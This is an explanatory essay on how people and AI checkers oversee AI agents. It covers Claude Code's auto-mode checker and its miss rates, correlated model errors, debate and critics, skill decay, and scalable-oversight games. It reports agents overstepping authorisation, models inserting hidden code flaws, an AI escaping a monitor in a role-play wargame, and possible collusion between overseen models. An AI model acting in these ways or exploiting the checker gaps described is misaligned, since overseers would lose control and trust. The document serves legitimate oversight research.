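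Reviewers can also refuse work that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler version. Another commenter on Wentworth's essay points out that this protects reviewers when they are unsure, but not when they are confident and have overlooked something. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were often confident in code that still had a defect.

Leike also suggests that if reviewers can't safely run a program before they approve it, writing their own version may be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. He adds that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

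### A proof too long for anyone to read

Sometimes a program can rule out flaws completely. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 20 working years to read it.

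In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) recorded that one independent checker accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes, each on a computer running dozens of processes in parallel.

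The checkers confirm that the proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, the statement is short. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. In words, the statement is that if the function equals zero at a number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the known exceptions −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.

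Even this short statement includes a detail that takes some expertise to judge. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point. An expert can see that this exclusion is harmless. But if someone had mistakenly restricted the statement to zeros whose real part was already ½, a trivial proof would pass every checker and leave the Riemann hypothesis unproved.

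According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement. People had added it to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before the proof existed, so Claude could not choose an easier statement to prove. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe the work of adding it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. After the release, the communities put the statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched it exactly.

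People can release Lean code without taking these precautions. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recommends running several tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. By 12 November, nobody had systematically run those tests on the papers.

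An ordinary user is also in a weaker position than the mathematicians, who had many experts to vet one famous statement. Someone who uses an agent to write software needs a new specification for each task and may be the only person who reads it. The programmers studied by Kaufman and colleagues rejected only about half of the incorrect assertions they saw, even though each was a single line.

### A deletion previewed in a copy

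A program can also check every effect of a file deletion if the harness first runs the command in a staged copy. In the September cleanup of a developer's test copy, either the number of files in such a preview or a single live file that the user recognised could have exposed the mistake.

To rule out a mistake by reading, the user would have had to check all 55,550 entries, which would have taken more than 15 hours at one entry per second. It would be better to give the harness a rule, such as "delete nothing outside the test copy", and have it check every entry.

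The user must then make sure that the rule means what they intend. The test copy contains junctions, so a live file could appear to be inside the copy while being stored elsewhere. If the harness compared only the folder names, it would approve deleting that file, so the rule has to refer to where each file is stored.

The preview must also be separate from the original files. If it contained junctions to the live files, as the test copy did, running the command in the preview could delete the live files.

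With a sound rule and a separate copy, a preview can show exactly which files a command would delete, but not whether the user will want one of them next month.

### Advice that takes years to judge

The results of some work can't be seen in advance. Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet is good for people in general.

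Suppose a user asks an agent how to invest their retirement savings. The user can confirm some flaws immediately, such as a wrong sum or a fund that doesn't exist. But advice without these errors can still be bad, and it may take ten years for the results to show this.

Even then, one outcome is weak evidence. If good advice beats a simple alternative in 60% of decades and worthless advice does so in 50%, a user who starts at even odds and sees the advice succeed should raise the probability that it was good to only about 55% (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55). Reliably distinguishing the two would take roughly 200 independent results, and one person invests for only a few decades. The model that gave the advice will also be long obsolete by the time the first result arrives.

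Hindsight can fail for other reasons. The discussion under Wentworth's essay includes the example of an expensive product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If the product fails, a worker may never learn whether their own part was at fault.

In cases like these, people can check the reasoning instead of the result. That helps when the reasoning contains a visible mistake, but it can also falsely reassure them. Participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often accepted wrong answers because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

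### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

AI is improving fastest where its work is easiest to check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They have begun to test agents on long, messy projects, including open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

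Training is a likely cause, because developers can turn a reliable check into a reward and train a model on it millions of times. Wei calls the resulting pattern "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a similar explanation in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*. The table shows how Wei's five conditions apply to the three cases above.

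| Condition | Formal proof | Deletion in a copy | Long-term advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as good | Yes, once they have fixed the statement | Yes, if the user has specified what to keep | Often not |
| A check takes seconds | Often, and minutes for a huge proof | Usually | No, it can take years |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only in large, slow studies |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes | Yes, for which files are lost | No, luck matters too much |
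| It is easy to rank many attempts | No, a proof is valid or it isn't | Yes, by counting wrongly deleted files | Only by opinion |

Models can keep improving at open-ended work even as the gap widens. METR's staff also found recent models clearly better than those of a year earlier on tasks that are hard to score. The rejected papers came from a first round of the test, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat with improved models.

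If the gap persists, people will need to check different things on each side of it. On verifiable tasks, programs can do most of the checking, and people mainly need to make sure the programs check the right thing. Human checking should remain reliable there if the specification is short and someone other than the agent wrote it before the work began.

On open-ended tasks, agents make more mistakes and there are fewer automatic checks, so more depends on human judgement. The rejected papers are encouraging because they show that reviewers can still recognise poor work. Frequent errors may also keep reviewers alert, if the low-prevalence effect applies to this kind of work. But the reviewers of those papers were experts whose job was to evaluate them. Someone who asks an agent for financial advice because they know little about finance is much less likely to notice bad advice.

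It will also become harder to tell whether agents are improving at open-ended work. If expert reviewers start accepting agents' papers, the papers may have become better, or their flaws may have become harder to see. Other researchers could find out which by trying to reproduce the results, but this would take far longer than reviewing the papers.

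## What AI checkers catch, and what they do to human skill

People can often confirm a flaw that they would not have found, so it makes sense to have an AI model look for flaws. Some checkers replace the user's judgement by allowing or blocking actions themselves, as Claude Code's auto mode does for most actions. Others inform the user's judgement by pointing out possible problems, as a model does when it comments on a programmer's code, and leave the decision to the user.

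An AI checker can replace the user or inform them, and researchers need to test these two roles differently. If the checker replaces the user, its detection rate determines how much harm gets through. If it informs the user, researchers have to measure the user's final decisions, because people can ignore a correct warning or believe a mistaken one. In both roles, the checker may leave people with less practice at finding flaws themselves.

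### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode doesn't check every action. In its engineering article on the checker, Anthropic describes three groups:

- Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do commands that match one of the user's narrow allow-rules. Auto mode ignores very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program.
- Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review and reverse them later.
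- Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the checker.

The checking model first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If not, the model considers the action again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second check cut that to 0.4%. But the second check also raised the share of real cases of agents overstepping their instructions that the model missed, from 6.6% to 17%.

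More than twenty rules describe what to block, such as mass deletions, sending internal data to outsiders, and switching off security logs. The checker must also decide whether the user agreed to the action. By default, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent chose a role with full administrative control, which the checker blocked.

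The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. This prevents the agent from persuading the checker to make a bad decision, and keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. But the checker also misses useful information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the checker some more context, such as whether a project has unsaved changes when the agent is about to run a command that would discard them.

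### What Anthropic's own figures show

In the tester trial, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Those commands were clearly dangerous, so the 17% miss rate on agents' real oversteps is a better guide to ordinary mistakes. That rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which the checker missed, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample, like the public incident reports, leaves out harm that nobody noticed.

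A checker that misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 3.6. The human testers' d′ would be about 0.8 if they refused harmless prompts as often as ordinary users do. Among 10,000 actions of which 10 are harmful, the checker would stop about 8 of the harmful ones and block about 40 harmless ones. The reluctant user in the earlier example stopped 2 harmful actions and refused 200 harmless ones.

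In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let the company analyse their data. A model graded each session on the severity and explicitness scales described earlier. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

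This comparison is much weaker evidence than the trial, because users chose their own mode. People who approve actions by hand may do so because their work is risky. Some may also have knowingly approved an action they had never asked for when prompted to review it.

The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. As an invented example, suppose each mode has 1,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm, and the systems flag all twelve harmful sessions. If they also flag 94 harmless sessions in manual mode and 244 in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be 6% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the modes are equally safe. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so we can't tell from the comparison which mode is safer.

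### Ambiguous requests and hidden effects

Two independent tests found far more misses. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 128 requests to delete code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many requests were vague, such as "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention". The simulated systems contained both the items the user meant and similar ones the agent was supposed to leave alone, and the researchers had decided in advance which were which.

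The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 (81%).

In 51 of the 115 cases, the checker never reviewed the action, because the agent had edited a file inside the project and such edits were exempt from review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for a job, it often changed the file that recorded the system's state instead, which had the same effect in the test. That exemption makes sense for ordinary source code, but less so for a project whose files control live services.

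Even among the actions it reviewed, the checker blocked only 30% of the unauthorised ones, compared with 32% of the authorised ones. This gives a combined d′ of about zero, so a block was no evidence that the agent had overstepped. Auto mode distinguished the two better when the task was to cancel jobs, stopping 47% of unauthorised actions and 11% of authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. They also tested only one agent model, in April, and Anthropic has changed the checker since. But the result fits the checker's design, because a model that can't read the output of the agent's commands will often have no way to determine who owns a job.

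The other test covered damage that a command's text doesn't reveal. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, extended the tasks that Zhong and colleagues had used to test their file system. In each of 102 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command but a safe tool. Under auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

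The researchers then replaced the checker with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in a closed environment with no network access, gives an AI model a short report of the effects, and undoes the command if the model rejects it. Harm fell to 6.9%, and Caper blocked just 2% of the harmless twins. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, in which the harm was not always hidden, harm fell less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

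Both checkers ran on the same OpenAI model, not the one Anthropic uses, so the test compares designs and doesn't give a miss rate for the actual product. It suggests that a checker needs the same information a person would. When Wu, Chen and colleagues gave their approving model the whole conversation but no report of effects, it prevented most of the harm only by also blocking 62% of the harmless twins.

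| Test of auto mode | Harm that got through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tester trial, clearly dangerous commands | 11% of commands | Not reported |
| Anthropic, real cases of overstepping | 17% of actions | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the checker reviewed | 70% of actions | 32% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 81% of actions | 20% |
| Wu, Chen and colleagues, damage hidden in a tool | 63% of tasks | 4% |

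The checker is therefore good at recognising dangerous commands but poor at judging whether a particular user wanted them or what a script will do. An attentive user who knows the project could help most by judging whether a command does what they wanted.

### What people added to the checker in the trial

The tester trial shows how much typical users would add, because Anthropic also ran the checker on the dangerous command that each tester saw. Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the testers refused only 6 that the checker allowed. The other counts follow from the totals:

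| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring every action to pass both the checker and the person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The checker alone stopped 89.0%, so human approval added about half a percentage point, and it interrupted every tester throughout the session. Adding the checker to human approval would have raised detection from 13.6% to 89.6%.

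People would have caught more of the commands the checker missed if their own misses had been independent of the checker's. They refused 14.6% of the commands the checker blocked (137 of 937), but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If they had refused both groups at their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16 of the checker's misses instead of 6. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that some commands were harder for both people and the checker to recognize as dangerous.

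Arguments for combining people and AI often assume that their misses are independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, imagines a laboratory in which a researcher notices 80% of hazards and an AI assistant notices 70%. Multiplying their miss rates (0.2 × 0.3) gives a combined miss rate of 6%. The same calculation for the trial (0.864 × 0.110) gives 9.5%, while the actual rate was 10.4%. The two figures are close only because the checker made nearly all the catches. If the misses were independent, people would have caught 13.6% of what the checker missed, but they caught less than half that share.

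People added so little mainly because they caught so few commands. A reviewer who could catch half of the checker's misses would raise detection from 89% to about 94%. But the testers didn't know about the checker. Someone who does may reasonably pay less attention, and would then add even less.

### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

A second AI model could take over the human's role as a backup, provided it catches what the first one misses. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap. Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. So the researchers corrected for the agreement they would expect by chance:

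similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about 1, so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. If they are instead both right on 85 questions and both wrong on 5, they agree 90% of the time, and their similarity is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. When one of these models checks the other against its own answers, it will be wrong on half of the other's mistakes, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

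Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models and compared those of similar accuracy from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. AI judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

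*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion in a larger comparison. When two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Polling many models may not help much either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), on 98.4% of questions at least one of 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

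All three studies used multiple-choice questions, and the two large comparisons used models that are now long outdated. None tested an agent together with its assigned checker. Claude Code's agent and checker could plausibly make the same mistake, since both are Anthropic models. An agent that oversteps has often read too much into the user's request, and the checker typically misses such actions because it reads too much into the user's consent.

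AI models' mistakes seem to resemble each other more than they resemble people's. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested how well people and four AI models could detect synthetic legal evidence in 999 images. Correctness on each image had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a smaller difference for judgements about AI safety, with correlations of 0.60 between two models and 0.41 between people and models. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and the AI 65.3%, but either the group or the AI was right on 78% to 79% of the items.

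To reach that 78%, someone would have to know whom to believe each time they disagreed. The benefit also varies by task. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that the growths radiologists find hard to diagnose in mammograms are also hard for AI. Even where people and AI make different errors, people have to catch a fair number of problems to be useful. In the tester trial, the correlation between people and the checker was only about 0.09, but human approval added almost nothing.

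### Critics and debates that help people judge

Early experiments with AI critics, which suggest flaws for a person to judge, were encouraging. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that people identified about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's criticisms, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

OpenAI tried the same approach on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into AI-written code and described them, and the company trained a critic on these examples. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human experts in 63% of cases. The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In that experiment, people mainly helped by rejecting false alarms,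 which is the job they find easier.

Debate gives a human judge two opposing advisers. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read. Two skilled human debaters argued for different answers and could show the judge quotations from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time. With only one adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, they were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues repeated the idea with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for judges who had neither the story nor a debate.

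These judges lacked only information. The debaters' job was to find the relevant quotation from a short story, which anyone can understand. A judge who can't follow the subject would have a harder time. Recchia and colleagues also point out that a debater may do better by choosing an answer that is easy to defend over one that is more likely to be true, especially when the true answer depends on patterns that are hard to put into words. They add that most such experiments recorded whether the judge reached the right verdict, not whether the judge had found the real flaw. They contributed a set of expert-checked correct and flawed solutions, with the errors marked, so that later experiments can test whether judges find the real flaw.

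More recent checkers can handle difficult material but still miss many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published AI research. Human researchers examined 316 mistakes it reported in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). When the researchers planted 90 mistakes, the checker found 60% of them. An author could therefore expect most reported mistakes to be real, but could not assume a paper is sound just because the checker reports none.

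People and AI critics also look for different things. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), AI reviewers of research papers mostly raised specific technical problems. Human reviewers raised an average of nine broader concerns per paper that no AI reviewer mentioned, for example about novelty or scope. A person who only works through an AI critic's list could miss those broader concerns.

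Help can also make people overconfident, as with the incomplete explanations that Kaufman and colleagues tested and the clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built. According to a 2010 review that Gan and Gan cite, people who use an imperfect aid tend to overlook problems it doesn't flag and to follow its wrong advice. Experts do this too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it.

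### How a better checker can leave weaker reviewers

So far, the evidence concerns how well people and checkers perform today. Gan and Gan model what happens over time, in an organisation whose staff need practice to keep their skills. The staff and an automated checker look for errors together, and the staff have to manage alone whenever the checker stops working. In the model, their combined sensitivity is

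d′² = b + K + G

Here b is the evidence that anyone could use without special training, K is the staff's specialist skill, and G is the evidence from the checker, which is zero when the checker is down. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the detection rate is

H = Φ(d′ − 1.645)

where Φ reverses the function z, turning a point on the bell curve back into the share of the area to its left.

While the checker works, an extra unit of skill improves detection less if the checker is better. With b = 0.25, raising K from 2 to 3 increases detection from 68% to 76% when the checker is weak (G = 2.25). When the checker is strong (G = 16), detection is already 99.6% at K = 2, and the increase adds only about a tenth of a percentage point.

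Skill also fades, by 15% per period in the example, unless the organisation pays for practice or training to replace it. The organisation weighs these costs against the harm from missed errors. When the checker is strong, it chooses to pay for much less practice, even though it knows that the checker will sometimes fail and that skills will fade.

| | Weak checker | Strong checker |
|---|---|---|
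| Evidence from the checker, G | 2.25 | 16 |
| Skill the staff keep, K | 5.12 | 0.48 |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| Detection when the checker first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 71.5% |

Readers can check the 21.5% by hand. Without the strong checker, d′² is 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73, so d′ is about 0.85, and Φ(0.85 − 1.645) is about 0.21. The fall from 75.0% to 21.5% is a difference between two hypothetical organisations, each of which had a working checker for a long period.

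The strong checker is still the better choice on average. Across periods when the checkers work and periods when they don't, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker. But while the checkers are down, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%. An organisation could guard against this by making sure its staff always have enough skill to catch at least half of all errors. This would raise the total cost by about 15% with the strong checker and by nothing with the weak one, because staff who use it already have that much skill.

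Retraining after a failure may come too late. If skill fades by 10% per period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, staff who need a skill level of at least 1 throughout must start at 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.37.

Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than estimating them from data. Their result also depends on people and the checker supplying separate evidence that can be added together. If both overlook the same errors, as they partly did in the tester trial, the formula overstates what they achieve together. For some tasks, a good checker could make human expertise more valuable, for instance if only an expert can interpret its warnings, and the organisation might then keep more skill.

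The model also assumes that everyone knows when the checker has failed. An automated checker for agents more often fails by allowing one bad action while appearing to work normally, and a person's skill doesn't help if nobody asks them to review that action. Gan and Gan propose testing the checker regularly on new planted errors drawn from current work.

Most people who answer permission prompts may have little skill to lose, since the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands without any checker. The model matters more for people who are good at finding errors, such as experienced code reviewers and security staff. It also applies when auto mode hands decisions back to users after repeated blocks, because those users will have had little recent practice. But a prompt that appears after three blocks in a row is much more likely to concern a real danger than an ordinary prompt is, so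 people have a good reason to read it.

### Colonoscopies after doctors began using AI

The closest real evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied several centres that had introduced such a system but still performed some procedures without it. Gan and Gan report that doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the unaided procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

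This is a drop of about a fifth, which is what the model would predict if doctors had lost some of their unaided skill. But the study was observational, so other changes could have caused the drop. The patients who had procedures without AI may have differed in the later period, or the doctors may have put less effort into those procedures.

The measure itself adds to the uncertainty. It is the share of procedures in which the doctor found an adenoma, not the share of adenomas that the doctor caught. If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, the doctors' detection rate fell from 71% to 56%. If the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to 32%, the doctors caught about 70% both times and lost no skill at all. (The 40% and 32% are invented.)

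Even a real fall in detection could come from habit rather than lost skill. A doctor used to waiting for a marker on the screen may search less actively without one, and might recover after a few unaided procedures. Lost skill would take longer to rebuild. Comparing two periods can't separate these explanations.

Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could test whether using an AI checker weakens people's own ability to find errors. An organisation would give the checker to its teams one at a time, in random order, and regularly test every team without it on cases with known errors. Researchers could then compare teams that have the checker with those still waiting for it, to separate its effect from other changes over time. Randomly assigning extra training to some teams would show whether practice prevents the decline.

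Other professions already require such practice. In the United States, nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. In a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well pilots landed by hand. A company that relies on people to catch what its AI checkers miss could similarly have those people review some work without the checkers, including work with planted errors, and track how many of the errors they find.

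## How oversight scales in games between weaker and stronger models

AI checkers will sometimes have to judge agents more capable than themselves. The difference in ability between an overseen system and its overseer, called the capability gap, is hard to study with human overseers because the same people would have to oversee a whole series of models. If the overseer is also a model, researchers can vary the gap by changing which models they pair.

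Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested 14 language models in four games. In each game, one model, the guard, tries to catch or stop an opponent that is trying to get past it. They used the results to estimate how often weaker guards would succeed against stronger opponents, and whether a chain of guards would do better than a single one.

### From win rates to ratings

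The models played each other in both roles. From the win rates, Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, E_G for its skill as a guard and E_H for its skill as an opponent. The ratings follow the Elo system used in chess, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning. The guard's chance is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

When the guard and its opponent have equal ratings, the guard wins half of its games. It wins about 24% if the opponent is rated 200 points higher, and about 9% if the opponent is rated 400 points higher. Each further 400 points divides the guard's odds of winning by ten.

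The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. These are also Elo ratings, but they don't measure skill at a particular game. An opponent can be 400 points ahead of a guard in general ability and still have the same rating as the guard in a game.

### When more ability stops helping

Engels and colleagues expect skill at any game to go through three stages as general ability grows. At first it stays flat because the player can't play at all. A toddler who doesn't know the legal moves in chess will lose every game, and being slightly cleverer won't help. Then skill rises with ability, which the researchers model as a straight line. With a slope of 1, each extra point of general ability adds one point to the game rating. Finally, skill levels off because nobody can play any better.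 Two perfect tic-tac-toe players will always draw, however intelligent they are.

They tested this idea on a counting game. Players take turns saying the next one to four numbers in a count, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then stopping at 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed all three stages. The least capable models wrote programs that played badly, and the most capable found the winning strategy, after which further ability made no difference. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the curve well, possibly because Chatbot Arena measures what people like as well as how capable a model is.

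Some oversight tasks could also reach the last stage. For example, if a harness blocks every deletion outside a chosen folder, greater capability won't help an agent delete files outside that folder.

### The four games

In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly working against them. The guard model plays the villagers and the opponent plays the Mafia member. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players talk and vote someone out. Models with more general ability played both roles better, but the improvement was faster for guards. Engels and colleagues tested only groups of this size, with villagers of equal ability, and warn that other versions of the game might scale differently.

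In the debate game, the guard is a judge who reads three rounds of argument between two debaters defending opposite answers to a question. More capable judges picked the right answer more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The debater result makes sense because each debater faces an equally strong opponent. This pattern held for three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth neither role improved much. The setup assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

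In the code game, the opponent puts a hidden flaw into an otherwise working program, and the guard has to say whether the program contains one. The opponents' skill rose steeply with general ability, while the guards' skill barely rose. The more capable opponents did better because they more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid flaws better. Guards caught working flaws about as often whether the opponent was strong or weak. The flaws were also simpler than those in real attacks, and people would have found many of them obvious.

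The wargame is a role-play about a fictional AI company. The opponent plays the company's AI, which tries to escape, and the guard plays the monitor that tries to contain it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates events over five simulated months and decides who won. Each pair of models played 50 times. Guards with greater general ability performed better, while opponents performed at about the same level regardless of ability, possibly because they all used similar strategies.

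The narrator's habits may also have influenced the results. It kept reusing stock ideas, and the same invented scientist appeared in 12% of the transcripts. Engels and colleagues add that describing an escape in a role-play is very different from carrying one out.

### Chains of guards

A guard that can't reliably oversee a much stronger model might oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. At each step, a trusted model checks a more capable, untrusted model, which becomes the next guard if the check succeeds. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

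Adding steps makes each step easier, because the guard and its opponent are closer in ability, but it also creates more opportunities to fail.

Suppose both roles have a slope of 1, and the final opponent is 400 points ahead of the first guard in general ability (a general gap of 400) but has the same rating in the game (a domain gap of 0). A guard would then be 400 game points ahead of an opponent with the same general ability, so this game favours guards.

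With one step, the first guard faces the final opponent directly. Their game ratings are equal, so it wins half the time.

With two steps, the guard first faces a model 200 general points above it. This model's rating as an opponent is 200 points below the guard's rating, so the guard wins about 76% of the time. That model then becomes the guard. Its guard rating is 200 points higher than the first guard's, so it also leads its opponent by 200 points and wins about 76% of the time. The chain succeeds 0.76 × 0.76 ≈ 58% of the time.

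| Steps | General gap at each step | Guard's lead in the game | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |

Two steps are best here, but adding more eventually makes the chain less likely to succeed than a single check. With ten steps, each would succeed 89% of the time, but the whole chain would succeed only 31%.

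A chain doesn't help if guards have no advantage over opponents of the same general ability. For example, if the two are evenly matched and the final opponent is 400 points ahead in both general ability and the game, one step succeeds about 9% of the time and two steps about 6%. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best in an evenly matched game when the slopes are 1.

The calculation treats each step as a separate game, but real steps may depend on each other. A bad model that passes the first check would become the next guard and might deliberately let other bad models through. The games also test whether a guard can catch an opponent on one occasion, but developers would want stronger evidence before trusting that opponent to oversee others.

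### Success rates at a gap of 400

Engels and colleagues used the ratings from their four games to estimate how often a chain would succeed if the final opponent were 400 Arena points ahead of the first guard. For each game, they chose the number of steps that made success most likely.

| Game | Guards' skill as general ability rises | Opponents' skill as general ability rises | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
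|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than opponents' | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays flat | 51.7% |
| Hidden flaws in code | Barely rises | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly stays flat | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimate for debate is far higher than those for the other games but hardly better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, a guard that acted at random would almost never win.

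The wargame has the lowest estimated success rate even though guards improved with ability and opponents hardly did, so the guards must have started far behind. Because a chain can consist of a single step, a single step can't succeed more often than the best chain, which succeeds 9.4% of the time. By the rating formula, the final opponent must therefore be rated at least 390 points above the first guard. The slope shows which side gains from further progress, but a guard that starts this far behind can still lose nearly every time.

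In the code game, guards have the advantage at low levels of ability, but opponents overtake them as both become more capable. A two-step chain is therefore best only within a limited range of capability gaps. Beyond that range, a single step is better.

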